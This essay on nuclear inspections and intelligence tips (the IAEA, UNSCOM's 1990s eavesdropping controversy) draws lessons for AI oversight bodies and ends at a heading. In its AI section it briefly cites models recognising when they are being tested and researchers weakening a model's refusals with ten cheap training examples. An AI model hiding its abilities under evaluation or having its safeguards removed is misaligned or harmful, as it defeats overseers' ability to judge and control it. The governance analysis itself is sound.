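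### How often tips come first

Baker examined how the agency came to investigate facilities in four states that really were undeclared. In Iran, North Korea and Syria, the agency learned of the facilities mainly or entirely from intelligence tips. In the fourth state, Iraq, the Security Council had given inspectors exceptional powers. The agency did not learn of the facilities mainly through its own normal processes in any of the four.

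Baker concludes that tips appear irreplaceable. A plausible reason is that the agency can check a known facility thoroughly but has no equally thorough way to search a whole country.

Four states are a small sample, though, and Baker notes that almost all the evidence comes from states where the Additional Protocol wasn't in force. The protocol has since helped inspectors identify small undeclared experiments in South Korea and Egypt, which the tally excludes because neither country was running a secret weapons programme. The tally also understates what inspectors achieved in North Korea, because they caught the false declaration before they knew where the waste might be.

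Intelligence services also choose where to look and what to pass on. American and Israeli agencies had strong reasons to watch Iran and Syria, and much weaker ones to report a friendly government. If nobody reported a secret plant in an allied country, it would be missing from the tally. This makes the tally poor evidence that tips reveal most of what is hidden, though it is still good evidence that inspectors need them.

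### How much one tip should count

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 2% of states like the one in the warehouse example have a secret enrichment plant. Suppose also that the agency would receive a tip like this one for half of the states that have a plant and for 5% of those that don't, because informants lie and analysts misread photographs.

Out of 1,000 such states, 20 would have a plant, and the agency would receive tips about 10 of them. It would also receive tips about 49 of the 980 innocent states. Only 10 of the 59 tips would be right, so one tip should raise the inspectors' estimate from 2% to about 17%. That justifies asking questions, but the state is still probably innocent.

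Bayes' rule, the standard method for updating a probability, gives the same answer in a form that is easier to reuse:

odds after the tip = odds before the tip × (chance of the tip if there is a plant ÷ chance of the tip if there isn't).

Here the odds before the tip are 1 to 49 and the ratio is 50% ÷ 5%, or 10. Multiplying the two gives new odds of 10 to 49, a probability of about 17%.

Suppose a second intelligence service reports the same warehouse. If it has its own source, inspectors can multiply the odds by 10 again, to 100 to 49, or 67%. But if both services heard the story from the same exile, the second would have passed it on whether it was true or false, so its report adds no evidence and the estimate should stay at 17%.

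Inspectors often won't know whether the two services share a source. If they think there is an even chance of this, the estimate rises only to about 23%. This is much closer to 17% than to 67%, because a false story is much more likely to reach the agency twice from one source than to come from two separate sources.

The last two rows of the table assume that inspectors then visit and take samples. They would find unexplained uranium in 60% of cases if there was a plant and in 1% if there wasn't.

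| Evidence | Chance of a secret plant |
|---|---|
| No tip | 2% |
| One tip | 17% |
| Two tips from the same source | 17% |
| Two tips with an even chance of a shared source | 23% |
| Two tips from separate sources | 67% |
| One tip, then no unexplained uranium | 8% |
| One tip, then unexplained uranium | 92% |

In this example, a good sample is stronger evidence than a second tip, even one from a separate source. The supplier's motives matter too. If a hostile government were so eager to accuse its neighbour that it would send such a tip 25% of the time even when the neighbour was innocent, one tip would raise the estimate only to about 4%.

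Secrecy about sources makes it hard to judge whether intelligence tips independently support each other. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) knows which government gave it a tip, but may not know where that government got it. Other governments on the IAEA's Board may not know either of these things. In 2011 the agency reported that more than ten member states had supplied information on Iran's suspected weapons work. Board members couldn't tell from this how many independent sources were behind the claims.

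### What Russia and Iran object to

Russia's main complaint is that other governments can't judge information whose origin they don't know. Grigory Berdennikov, Russia's governor on the Board, argued in a 2014 speech quoted by Jenkins that the agency should disclose the source of any information it hadn't collected through its own inspections, and defend that information in open discussion at the Board. Maslov and Ustinov similarly would let a tip influence inspections and conclusions only if the agency was ready to defend it before member states.

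They add that third-party information was the basis for almost all the Board's findings that a state had broken its agreement. This is wrong for at least two of the six cases they list. Romania's new government asked inspectors to investigate what the old one had done, and Libya admitted its own programme. Russia also has an interest in the matter, since it has been close to several of the accused governments. But its argument about hidden origins doesn't depend on its motives, and the Bayesian example supports part of that argument.

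Iran objects that the tips may be forged. In 2020 it denied that papers based on "fabricated information" from intelligence services gave the agency any right to make requests. Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, thinks such doubts are reasonable for the warhead papers. He cites a journalist's claim that German intelligence got them from a member of an exile group hostile to Iran's government. He also notes that the agency never showed Iran the full set, and that the papers contained errors nobody has satisfactorily explained. He concedes that there is no proof of forgery.

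The hardest problem is how the accused state can respond to the evidence against it. An innocent government can't point out a forged signature on a page it isn't allowed to see. But showing the page to a guilty government might let it work out who leaked it, and that person could be killed.

The IAEA replies that it takes nothing at face value, as Amano said in 2018 when Netanyahu was accusing the agency of moving too slowly. The IAEA had explained in a 2014 document that it had found some third-party information credible and some not. In one well-known case, in 2003, Mohamed ElBaradei, then director general, rejected intelligence that Iraq had restarted its nuclear work. But the 2014 document doesn't give the number of tips that failed or the reasons, so outsiders can't tell how demanding the checks are.

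Rauf, who used to head the agency's office for verification and security policy, is critical of both the agency and its members. He told Gevorgyan in March 2026 that the IAEA by definition can't verify intelligence independently. In his view, a tip can justify asking questions, but the agency needs further evidence before it does more. He thinks reliance on intelligence has helped politicise the process, and notes that the United States pays about a quarter of the regular budget. He also thinks the agency's reputation for independence has recovered under the current director general, Rafael Grossi.

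Rauf's claim about verification is too strong if it covers every tip. Inspectors usually can't confirm that an intercepted phone call is real, but if the caller mentions a warehouse, they can test the warehouse. The claim fits documents such as the warhead papers much better.

He and Kelley have proposed borrowing a procedure from the treaties on chemical weapons and nuclear tests. The accusing state would present its evidence to a council of member states, and the accused would reply. Under the chemical weapons treaty, the council can then stop an inspection, while under the test ban treaty an inspection needs its approval. The procedure would solve the problem of anonymous accusers and give the accused a hearing. However, the test ban treaty isn't in force, and no state requested such an inspection in the chemical weapons treaty's first 25 years. Having to accuse another government openly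 is probably one reason for the lack of requests, so the IAEA might receive fairer but far fewer tips under this procedure.

As a smaller reform, the agency could tell the Board how many separate original sources it believes support a claim, and which parts inspectors have confirmed themselves. This would expose fewer informants than showing the documents, but the accused state would still be unable to challenge a forgery.

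### Accusations of leaks

The IAEA's secrecy rules don't bind the states that give it intelligence. In 2012 the Associated Press published a graph that appeared to show Iranian calculations of a nuclear explosion. Officials from a country critical of Iran had leaked it to strengthen their case. Hibbs believes the IAEA had probably already seen the graph and was debating whether it was genuine. A state that gets tired of waiting for inspectors can take its evidence to the press, and the agency may then look careless or biased even though it disclosed nothing.

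Since June 2025, when Israel attacked Iran and killed a number of its nuclear scientists, Iranian officials and media have alleged that the IAEA passed confidential information to Israel, including scientists' names. Iran's parliament voted that month to suspend cooperation with the agency. Grossi had complained shortly before the attack that Iran had obtained confidential IAEA documents.

Iran also blames the agency's reporting for the attack, which came less than two weeks after a critical report. Another attack followed a report in early 2026. Rauf told Gevorgyan that people naturally connect the reports with the attacks, but that it is wrong to treat the reports as the basis for military action. Grossi said in June 2025 that inspectors had no proof of a systematic Iranian effort to build a bomb. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that he was making a case for war.

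In 2014, when member states asked how it protected their information, the IAEA said that staff see information on nuclear safeguards only on a need-to-know basis, that the safeguards department's computer network is separate from the rest of the agency's, and that the system logs all activity for auditors. An earlier IAEA report, quoted by Baker, claimed that since 1970 there had been no substantiated case of disclosure and no complaint from any inspected state, but at least one state has since complained.

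It is much harder to establish whether the agency leaked anything to Israel. Its logs could show who opened a file on an Iranian scientist, but not whether that person repeated the name. Israel could also have learned the names from its own spies or from the scientists' published papers. Iran can't inspect the logs, and the agency can't fully disclose them without exposing other states' secrets.

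## What happened when inspectors in Iraq exchanged information with intelligence agencies

In the 1990s, UN inspectors in Iraq exchanged information with Western intelligence agencies. This helped the inspectors uncover a nuclear weapons programme, but Iraq later used the exchange to discredit them. The United States admitted that it had benefited from the exchange in ways that went beyond disarmament. Iran, by contrast, has no public proof that inspectors passed its secrets to Israel.

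### The inspectors and their powers

A US-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait in early 1991. As a condition of the ceasefire, the UN Security Council required Iraq to give up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, along with missiles that could fly more than 150 kilometres. The Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to deal with everything except the nuclear programme, which it assigned to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The IAEA formed an Action Team, outside its normal structure, that reported only to the director general and the Council.

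These inspectors could go anywhere and question anyone, and Iraq had no say over their nationality or equipment. Kelley (2023), who was a deputy leader of the Action Team, calls this one of the most intrusive inspection regimes ever forced on a defeated state in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament*. From 1992, one deputy was always an American on loan from a US nuclear laboratory and the intelligence community.

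The Council expected quick results. Jacques Baute, who later headed the Action Team, recalls deadlines of 15 and 45 days for work that took closer to 15 years. His recollections are part of *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a series of recorded conversations from PNNL, an American government laboratory. The team had six or seven members when he joined full time in 1994 and a little over 20 by 2003.

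UNSCOM's inspections ended in 1998. Its successor, the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), worked in Iraq from November 2002 until just before the American-led invasion of March 2003. The Action Team returned with UNMOVIC under a new name.

### Why inspectors needed tips

Iraq's first nuclear declaration was a few paragraphs long and listed only what the IAEA already knew about. Inspectors needed outside leads to find the rest. In June 1991, governments that had studied overhead imagery directed them to an army barracks where Iraq was hiding uranium enrichment equipment it had moved from a plant at Tarmiya.

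Iraqi officials blocked the inspectors at the barracks, and trucks left with the equipment. The inspectors followed by car and took photographs while Iraqi soldiers shot at them. According to another of the PNNL conversations, one picture showed a huge round magnet from a calutron, a machine that enriches uranium with magnetic fields. The IAEA's director general then travelled to Iraq, which promised full access and on 7 July declared more of its programme.

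A second tip, that September, had to reach inspectors quickly because Iraq was moving incriminating documents from building to building to hide them. Baute told PNNL that a human source in Iraq revealed two of the temporary locations, and that the information reached the IAEA while the papers were still there. Iraqi officials took back the documents that inspectors found in the first building. The next day the inspectors searched another building and refused to hand over the documents they found, so the Iraqis held the inspectors in the car park for several days. Two progress reports that the inspectors got out of the country described the nuclear weapons programme that Iraq had always denied having.

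Baute, who wasn't at the car park, warns against giving intelligence all the credit. He considers it tremendously important but thinks it was probably a limited share of what inspectors used. Iraq handed over a large batch of documents in 1995, after the defection of Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had run the weapons programme. Some intelligence leads were wrong. Kelley says French military divers found nothing when they searched the River Tigris for the cooling pipes of a reactor that was supposedly under a housing complex.

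### What each side received

Before entering Iraq, inspectors spent several days at a facility in Bahrain called "Gateway", where intelligence staff from several coalition countries briefed them. The United States disguised the sources of its information before sharing it. Every inspector learned enough to understand the mission, but some American and British inspectors also got detailed instructions on what to look for and where.

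The United States lent UNSCOM a U-2 spy plane with UN markings, and UNSCOM decided where it flew. The Action Team could keep the plane's photographs in a safe. American satellite pictures were too secret to hand over, so analysts traced them into line drawings and numbered the buildings.

The drawings were meant to protect the satellites' secrets. Inspectors were not supposed to show them to the Iraqis but did so almost at once. Iraqi officials then used the American building numbers when they answered questions. When inspectors later obtained documents with Iraq's own numbering, the officials refused to say which buildings those numbers referred to, so Iraq could use the drawings to confuse the inspectors.

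Information went back to governments in two ways. The Action Team sent its findings, daily reports and photographs to UNSCOM in New York, which routinely passed them to the Council's five permanent members. China and Russia, which were more sympathetic to Iraq, therefore saw the same reports as the United States. Inspectors also returned to Bahrain after each mission to brief the coalition's intelligence staff on what they had seen. China and Russia took no part in these briefings.

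Rolf Ekeus, the Swedish diplomat who chaired UNSCOM until 1997, told Gellman (1999), a Washington Post reporter, that American team leaders had reported straight to Washington during one of the first controversial inspections in 1991. Ekeus said he had objected strongly and stopped it.

The search for Iraq's gas centrifuges shows why intelligence agencies wanted to hear back from inspectors. The agencies had followed Iraq's purchases in Europe for years, so inspectors could look for particular serial numbers. If inspectors found a machine, the agencies knew their information about its supplier was right and could investigate what else that company had sold. If the machine wasn't where the agencies expected, Iraq might have a site they didn't know about. Kelley considers the team's discoveries about these supply routes vital to the stricter export controls that followed the war.

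### The argument for two-way sharing

David Albright's research group, the Institute for Science and International Security, defended the exchange after Hans Blix, the former IAEA director general, took over UNMOVIC. Some senior inspectors wanted to stop passing information back to governments to protect themselves from accusations of spying, which the institute called shortsighted.

States hold leads from satellites, agents, defectors and intercepted messages, which inspectors can check on the ground. The paper argues that if inspectors report what they find, the state can correct its analysis and send better leads. The state can also see whether inspectors are using its information properly, which makes it more willing to keep sharing, and it can prosecute companies at home that broke export laws.

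Suppose an agency has two informants in Iraq, and each has named five hidden workshops. Inspectors find three of the first informant's workshops and none of the second's. If the inspectors report this, the agency knows whose next tip to pass on. Otherwise, it may keep sending tips from both, and the inspectors will waste visits checking the second informant's claims. The agency also can't judge how much weight to give two reports of the same site unless it learns how often each informant is wrong.

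ISIS accepts that states must not use inspections for intelligence missions outside the inspectors' mandate. It wants sharing to follow "a controlled procedure" but does not say what the controls would be or who would enforce them, even though reports about UNSCOM had already shown how important those details were.

### The eavesdropping reports of 1999

On 6 January 1999 the Washington Post and the Boston Globe reported that UNSCOM had helped the United States eavesdrop on the Iraqi government. The Post article, by Barton Gellman, relied on confidants of Kofi Annan, the UN secretary-general. On 2 March Gellman reported a separate operation that the United States had allegedly hidden from UNSCOM.

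| | Radio operation | Camera operation |
|---|---|---|
| What it intercepted | Coded radio messages of the security services that hid weapons | Microwave messages between Iraqi commanders and ordinary army units |
| How it worked | Inspectors carried scanners, and later used a fixed device | Technicians hid antennas in the relay stations for UNSCOM's cameras |
| Did UNSCOM know? | Yes, it had asked for the help | No, apart from its American deputy chairman, who was allegedly told |
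| Evidence | The US government confirmed the operation in January 1999 | Unnamed officials and documents described it, and the US government would not comment |

The radio operation had a legitimate purpose. Iraq often seemed to know where inspectors were going and moved evidence before they arrived. UNSCOM hoped to catch the people moving it by listening to their radio traffic. But those people also guarded Saddam Hussein, so the same intercepts could help anyone who wanted to attack or overthrow him.

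UNSCOM could record the messages but needed other countries to interpret them. *U.S. Says It Collected Iraq Intelligence Via UNSCOM* (Lippman and Gellman, 1999) reports that in 1996 and 1997 UNSCOM had the recordings delivered by hand to analysis centres in Britain, Israel and the United States. In 1998 a new device sent the data by satellite to the NSA, which passed only some of it back to UNSCOM, according to a Wall Street Journal report described in The Irish Times' *UN must 'act firmly' on US spy charges*.

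UNSCOM took the risk of collecting the messages, but the United States decided how much of them UNSCOM could read. Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament* reports that the US government acknowledged giving UNSCOM's leaders the parts relevant to disarmament and keeping other material. Ekeus had complained in a September 1996 letter to the director of the CIA that UNSCOM had carried out three "special collection missions" that year and had been denied the data.

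Richard Butler, the Australian who succeeded Ekeus, insisted that UNSCOM had never spied for anybody. The State Department denied that the United States had worked with UNSCOM to undermine the Iraqi government. Lippman and Goshko (1999), in *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied*, pointed out that this denial concerned only the purpose of the work. It left open whether the intercepts had also been useful for other purposes.

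The alleged camera operation would be a more serious abuse, because it had nothing to do with disarmament. In March 1996 UNSCOM began sending pictures from its cameras at Iraqi weapons sites to Baghdad by radio. According to Gellman's sources, the American technicians who built the relay stations were intelligence operatives. Officials told him they had considered the risk that the operation would discredit arms inspections, but thought discovery was unlikely and the stakes were high enough to justify the risk. They also wanted a source of Iraqi military messages that didn't depend on a multinational body.

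Ekeus found the story hard to believe, because Iraqi agents were always taking the relay stations apart and should have noticed an extra antenna. But some UNSCOM technicians had detected unexplained bursts of radio signals when U-2 planes flew over. Gellman's report deserves some weight because he had several sources and had seen or heard of classified documents, but it remains unconfirmed. Britain's official inquiry into the Iraq war still wrote only of "allegations" in *Development of UK strategy and options, September to November 2002* (2016).

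Two other claims have weaker support. Scott Ritter, a former UNSCOM inspector, wrote that nine CIA officials were on an inspection team in Iraq during a failed coup in June 1996 and might have organised the coup. According to CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*, he did not offer proof of all his claims. Newspapers also reported that the radio intercepts had helped the United States choose targets when it bombed Iraq in December 1998. The White House denied that intelligence gathered for UNSCOM had been used for "regime-change activities", but did not explicitly deny that it had been used to choose bombing targets.

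### What the reports cost UNSCOM

UNSCOM lost access to Iraq before the reports appeared, so they didn't cause the loss. Iraq banned inspections on 5 August 1998 and monitoring on 31 October. The inspectors left in December, just before American and British air strikes, and the first reports appeared three weeks later. Iraq said it would discuss the inspectors' return only after the Security Council lifted economic sanctions.

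The effect on UNSCOM's standing is clearer. Iraq had long accused it of spying, and could now cite American confirmation of part of the charge. Butler announced on 4 February that he would not seek another term, though he had been under attack in the Council before the articles appeared. Russia called for UNSCOM's abolition. According to Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*, Annan, Butler and Ekeus worried that the charges would make future arms control agreements harder to verify.

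In December 1999 the Council replaced UNSCOM with UNMOVIC, a decision that the British inquiry links to the spying allegations. Iraq rejected the new arrangement too, because it offered no certain end to sanctions, and kept inspectors out until November 2002. The eavesdropping does not account for all of that gap of almost four years, but it made it much easier for Iraq's supporters to argue for keeping UNSCOM out.

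### Blix's one-way rule

A panel of 20 experts had already proposed new rules in March 1999, in *Letter dated 27 March 1999, from the Chairman of the Panels Established* (Amorim, 1999). Fourteen of the experts came from UNSCOM and the IAEA, so the panel was not hostile to inspections. It wanted the relationship with intelligence providers to be "one-way only", but accepted that inspectors might need to talk to providers to clarify a tip or refine an assessment. It also wanted UN employees to replace most staff on loan from governments, and the commission to buy its monitoring equipment independently.

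UNMOVIC recruited and paid its own inspectors. At a public event in March 2004, reported in Powell's *Seeking the Truth* (2004), Blix said his policy was that agencies could tell inspectors where to look but had to understand that there was "no quid pro quo". He was trying to reassure Iraq, which feared that inspectors would tell foreign agencies where to target its conventional weapons. Powell calls that fear valid, and two of the governments that supplied tips later invaded Iraq.

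New contracts could not rule out divided loyalties. As his inspectors arrived in Baghdad, Blix admitted that some might be spies and said he would order any spies out, according to a Reuters report quoted by the Institute for Public Accuracy. *Misunderestimated Arms Control* (Hatt, 2001) advises inspection bodies to pay their intelligence analysts but assume that they will keep links with their former agencies. Hatt, a British defence official who had been an UNSCOM commissioner, thought those links could usefully bring in new information. They are also an obvious way to get around a rule that information may flow in only one direction.

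### How the last tips turned out

Governments gave the Action Team almost no information between 1998 and 2002. They began to supply leads again as inspections resumed. Britain, for example, prepared a list of ten suspect sites and planned a second list of ten people to interview. The CIA supplied information on many sites, and officials said publicly that it had shared everything on those it considered high or medium priority. The US Senate Intelligence Committee concluded in 2004 that it had not.

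By January 2003 inspectors had visited some of the suggested sites. Blix told PBS that they found a dump of conventional ammunition, illegally imported material for rockets, and a stash of nuclear documents. None of the visits turned up weapons of mass destruction. Blix began to wonder how bad the other intelligence was if these were the best tips.

Kelley is harsher about the nuclear leads. He says much of the information governments provided in 2002 repeated suspicions from about ten years earlier that inspectors had long since settled. The Action Team concluded that the CIA's experienced Iraq analysts had moved on after 1998 and that newcomers were recycling their predecessors' files.

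In February 2003 the United States gave the IAEA letters that appeared to show Iraq arranging to buy uranium from Niger. Baute's team determined within weeks that the letters were forged, partly because one carried the name of a foreign minister who had left office years before its date. Unlike the papers on Iran's warhead research, these letters contained claims that anyone could check against public records.

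Inspectors following tips in 2002 and 2003 found no weapons of mass destruction mainly because Iraq no longer had any. Even without the one-way rule, feedback to the agencies could not have produced a correct tip about where to find them.

Feedback might not have changed the agencies' minds. The United States received the Action Team's findings throughout the 1990s, yet its analysts still sent back questions that those findings had answered. Blix also reported publicly to the Security Council in early 2003, so Washington knew, despite his rule, that the tips were failing. ISIS's argument depends on agencies correcting their analysis when they learn it was wrong, which requires analysts to read the replies and leaders to be willing to hear them.

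### One-way or two-way

Acton (2014) concludes in *International Verification and Intelligence* that sharing information creates risks for both intelligence agencies and inspectors but is critical to verifying arms control agreements. He considers their strengths complementary, because agencies are better at finding the first signs of cheating and inspectors have the legitimacy to check them on site. He wants sharing to become more common and less controversial.

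Sharing information in Iraq carried risks for both the inspectors and the intelligence agencies. When UNSCOM interviewed Hussein Kamel after his defection, it brought a contract interpreter. Kamel demanded that the man leave, saying "He works for me!" If that was true, anything UNSCOM had discussed in front of the interpreter could have reached Baghdad, including tips from intelligence agencies. The UN had few ways to vet contract interpreters.

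Governments were also careless with the inspectors' secrets. After the 2003 invasion, a US Army office published part of a draft Iraqi declaration that contained sensitive information about bomb design. The inspectors noticed and asked for it to be removed.

The inspectors' largest loss was their reputation for independence, and a one-way rule would have protected it only in part. The rule would have prohibited the radio operation, in which UNSCOM collected messages and gave them to foreign agencies. But it would also have taken away a method UNSCOM had adopted because Iraq kept hiding evidence from ordinary inspections. The rule would not have stopped the alleged camera operation, because whoever hid the antennas was not following UNSCOM's rules. The panel's advice to buy equipment independently and employ inspectors directly would have been more useful against the camera operation.

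Telling an agency whether its tip was right is much less dangerous than collecting messages for it, and brings most of the benefits ISIS describes. The panel's exception for clarifying tips already allows some of this. Inspectors could limit their answer to the question the tip raised, record it and make it available to every member of the Council.

Even a short answer to an intelligence agency can reveal too much. Blix's inspectors found a conventional ammunition dump that was legal but would have interested anyone planning to bomb Iraq. Describing it in a reply would have confirmed a military target. If the inspectors had said only that the site contained no prohibited weapons, the agency would still have learned that its source was wrong.

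## Which nuclear lessons apply to AI

The nuclear and Iraq inspections suggest four rules for an AI oversight body. It should treat outside intelligence as a lead to check, give those who supply information something useful in return, refuse to collect information for intelligence agencies, and require its staff to keep commercial secrets. But the inspectors were looking for physical things such as uranium, centrifuges and missiles, and some critics doubt that their methods can work on software.

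### Weighing uranium and testing models

Nuclear inspectors can count centrifuges and measure how enriched a sample of uranium is. Rost (2026) argues in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that there are no equivalent measurements for AI capabilities. A successful test shows that a model can carry out an attack, but a failed one may only mean that the tester asked in the wrong way. Rost adds that people may need to be as capable as a model to judge its abilities, whereas nuclear inspectors face no such requirement. In research that Rost cites, some models could also recognize tests with up to 80% accuracy. Unless someone solves these measurement problems, an "IAEA for AI" would copy the agency's structure without the measurements that make its findings credible.

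Supporters of the analogy reply that inspectors could instead check how a company makes a model. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) accepts that a finished model is intangible but notes that training one takes enormous amounts of equipment and electricity. If growth continued at its recent pace, the largest training run of 2030 could use 5 gigawatts, as much as a city of a million people. An agency could monitor the chips in a data centre of that size much as the IAEA monitors a declared enrichment plant. Baker thinks the difficulties could become no worse than those governments managed in nuclear arms control, if someone first develops secure, affordable ways to check what chips have done without exposing their users' data.

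*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) describes a tamper-proof module for AI chips that could confirm a training run had stayed below a given number of operations without revealing anything else about it. But manufacturers would mostly build the module into new chips, and older chips without it would keep running for years.

This reply works if the rule limits computing power, but less well if it concerns what a model can do, because the computing needed for a given ability keeps falling. AI has no agreed quantity like the IAEA's eight kilograms of plutonium. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose banning training runs above 10^24 operations and monitoring those above 10^22. They cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At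 that rate, it would fall a hundredfold in a little over four years, and a run just below the monitoring threshold could then produce a model that had once required a banned run. They therefore also want to restrict research into better training methods, which they concede is controversial. Governments that rejected this restriction would have to keep lowering the thresholds until they covered ordinary computers.

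A better reply to Rost is that nuclear inspectors can't prove a negative either. They can account precisely for the material a state has declared, but a clean sample from one warehouse doesn't show that the country has no secret plant. Testing a model for hidden abilities is more like searching for a secret plant than like weighing declared uranium. The IAEA's accounting methods may therefore suit AI poorly, but the methods it developed for handling tips about secret plants could still be useful.

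### What changes when the secret is a model

An inventory can reveal the theft of eight kilograms of plutonium, but not the copying of a model's weights, because the developer still has the originals. Recovering the stolen copy doesn't help much, because the thief may have made others. Gomes notes that anyone with downloaded weights can run and alter them without the original developer, and cites an experiment in which researchers weakened a model's refusals with ten training examples for less than $0.20.

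The information that inspectors exchange may also be dangerous in itself. A report that a building contains centrifuges doesn't explain how to build one, but the full record of an AI hacking test may let a reader repeat the attack. The difference is partly one of degree, since the IAEA also sees centrifuge designs that would help a bomb programme.

The IAEA makes its agreements with governments, but an AI oversight body often deals directly with a company, whose interests may differ from its government's. The company can challenge a domestic body in court, but it would probably depend on its government to represent it before an international one. That government might trade away the company's secrets or protect the company from a justified inspection.

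Most of the leading AI developers are in the United States. According to Epoch AI figures that Gomes cites, the country has about three-quarters of the world's computing power in large clusters of AI chips, and China has about 15%. The United States usually gives nuclear inspectors tips about other countries, but many tips about AI would concern American companies. The government best placed to supply intelligence would therefore also have the strongest reason to control where it went.

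### Checking the tip

When the IAEA receives a tip, it compares it with other evidence and, if it can, sends inspectors to take samples. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) attributes much of the agency's success to checking states' declarations, inspectors' findings and outside information against each other in this way.

Krawec recommends the same approach for AI, using developers' voluntary disclosures, open sources, and measurements or inspections by outsiders. Tips from governments aren't on that list. An oversight body should add them but keep them separate, so that if a tip and a newspaper story come from the same informant, nobody mistakes the story for independent confirmation.

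An AI oversight body can check a tip that a model is capable of something dangerous by testing the model, but to check a tip that managers ignored a warning, it needs records or witnesses. Nuclear inspectors have to worry about false tips from hostile governments and exiles, while an AI body would also have to consider false tips from a competitor that wanted to delay a rival's launch.

The biggest difference is that evidence can disappear much faster in AI. Syria needed several weeks to clear the site of its bombed reactor, but a developer could delete a model or send it to another country within hours. Scher and colleagues would require a state to admit inspectors within 24 hours, and would let officials search people and vehicles leaving the site in the meantime. These searches might catch someone removing chips, but they wouldn't detect a transfer of the model's weights over the internet.

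An AI oversight body therefore needs to secure the evidence before it reveals what it suspects. Developers could regularly give it digital fingerprints of their logs and models. The body would learn nothing about the contents, but could later tell if a developer had altered a file or couldn't produce it. This wouldn't help with a model the developer had never registered.

With that addition, the lesson applies well to AI. It is also the easiest of the four to adopt, since it requires no treaty and CAISI already has the staff to run tests.

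### Giving something back

States that accept nuclear inspections get access to nuclear technology. Governments that give the IAEA tips can learn some of the results if they sit on its Board. In Iraq, the inspectors told intelligence agencies much more.

Belfield proposes that countries exporting advanced chips refuse large quantities to any state that does not meet an international AI agency's standards. The agency would also help countries use AI for public purposes, as the IAEA does with nuclear energy. Access to chips could persuade a country that has to import them, but it offers much less to the United States, which would be granting that access and whose companies already have most of the chips.

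National bodies can offer more specific benefits. CAISI can tell a developer about a flaw in its own model before release, and tell an intelligence agency whether its tip was right. It can do both without revealing anyone else's secrets. But if it told a developer exactly how its model compared with a competitor's, it would be disclosing the competitor's information in exchange for the developer's.

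Giving agencies feedback on their tips is riskier for AI than for nuclear inspections. An agency can do little with the news that a suspected enrichment plant is a dairy. But if CAISI confirms that a model can break into a common brand of router, a spy agency may want the model. CAISI should therefore tell the agency only whether the test supported its tip, and send the details only to those who need them to fix the problem.

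### Not collecting for spies

UNSCOM's inspectors damaged their reputation by intercepting radio messages that were also useful to foreign intelligence services. UNSCOM's successor hired its own staff and said it would accept tips but share nothing in return.

An AI oversight body can't separate itself so fully from intelligence agencies. CAISI is part of the same government as the NSA and borrows specialists from it. An intelligence agency also has less need to hide equipment in an inspection, because a legitimate safety test can itself produce useful intelligence, such as a list of software flaws.

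The oversight body therefore needs limits on who can choose its tests and what they can do with the results, as well as a ban on collecting information. Before it accepts an agency's request for a test, it could ask whether the test would help protect the public even if the agency never saw the result. By that standard, it would accept a request to test whether a model can break into hospitals but reject one to test whether it can break into a particular foreign ministry.

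An international body should have a rule closer to UNMOVIC's, because its member states would include rivals. If it collected intelligence for one of them, the others would have good reason to stop cooperating.

### Secrets that staff can carry away

IAEA staff must keep industrial secrets even after they leave the agency, and may see only the files they need. Many officials who handle AI companies' information have similar duties.

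The temptation to breach these duties is stronger in AI. A nuclear inspector who remembers a centrifuge design can't do much with it without a factory and scarce materials, but an AI evaluator could tell a competitor in a few minutes how another developer improved its training, and the competitor may already have the chips and engineers to try it.

Confidentiality duties can't protect a model's weights from outside hackers, so the oversight body should get a copy only when someone has justified the need for it.

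Companies' fear of losing trade secrets can stop an inspection system before it starts. Belfield recalls that this fear led the American drug industry to lobby in the 1990s against a system for verifying the ban on biological weapons. An AI oversight body would need protections that companies could examine before agreeing to inspections. The nuclear lesson applies here only if combined with technical limits on what the body's staff can take away.

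### Who would see the raw data

The published proposals for international AI inspections differ most in how much the inspectors would see.

| Proposal | Who may see raw data | What limits competitive or military use |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | The technical body's staff and inspectors from the United States and China; both governments also receive everything the body has | Logged access and a ban on inspectors removing data from the site; no stated ban on other uses by the two governments |
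| Belfield | As few people as possible, since remote checks would hide the content of computations | Narrow inspections of randomly chosen chips; pilot projects would have to settle the detailed rules |
| Krawec | Everyone, for a database of public sources; only a central authority, for lists of a data centre's hardware | Confidential handling by an authority that doesn't yet exist |

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that wants governments to halt progress towards superintelligence. Their draft agreement would require the operator of a monitored training run to show the technical body all its code and data. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve the run in writing. The inspectors couldn't take data away, but the host country would have to give the body copies of the partly trained and finished models on request.

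The draft then removes much of this protection. It requires the technical body to give the United States and China all the information it receives or generates, unfiltered. Read literally, this includes the copies of models and any tips, so a country that reported a secret data centre in China would be telling the Chinese government. The commentary suggests borrowing originator control from intelligence agencies, but a supplier couldn't use it to keep a tip from either government if the body may withhold nothing.

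The draft is designed this way because neither government would trust a neutral body to decide what it could see, and each would want to reach its own conclusions. Its ban on the largest training runs should also make a leaked method less valuable commercially. But the method would be very valuable to a government planning to break the agreement. Other countries would also be exposing their companies' secrets to two powers that could do little to punish each other for misusing them.

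Belfield deals with the same fear in the opposite way. The proposed agency would probably consist of American allies, partly because the United States and its allies worry about Chinese espionage. Inspectors would learn whether companies were using their chips for an undeclared training run, but not what the chips were computing. This arrangement is much safer for companies, but it would leave out China, which has the second-largest computing capacity. It also wouldn't protect the results of tests on the models themselves, which Belfield expects national institutes to share with each other after removing some confidential details.

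Krawec proposes starting with the public database, because researchers could build it without anyone's permission. It would collect news reports, company announcements, scientific papers and leaks. The leaks need more care, because an organised public collection of them would help competitors and spies as well as researchers. The hardware lists would be confidential, and Krawec considers them much less feasible for now because no authority has the power to demand them.

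Where it can work, Belfield's approach of collecting less is the most convincing of the three, because nobody can misuse data that the inspectors never received. It suits questions about chips, but an oversight body that wants to know whether a company is hiding something about a model will have to examine the model.

### A tip about a hidden capability

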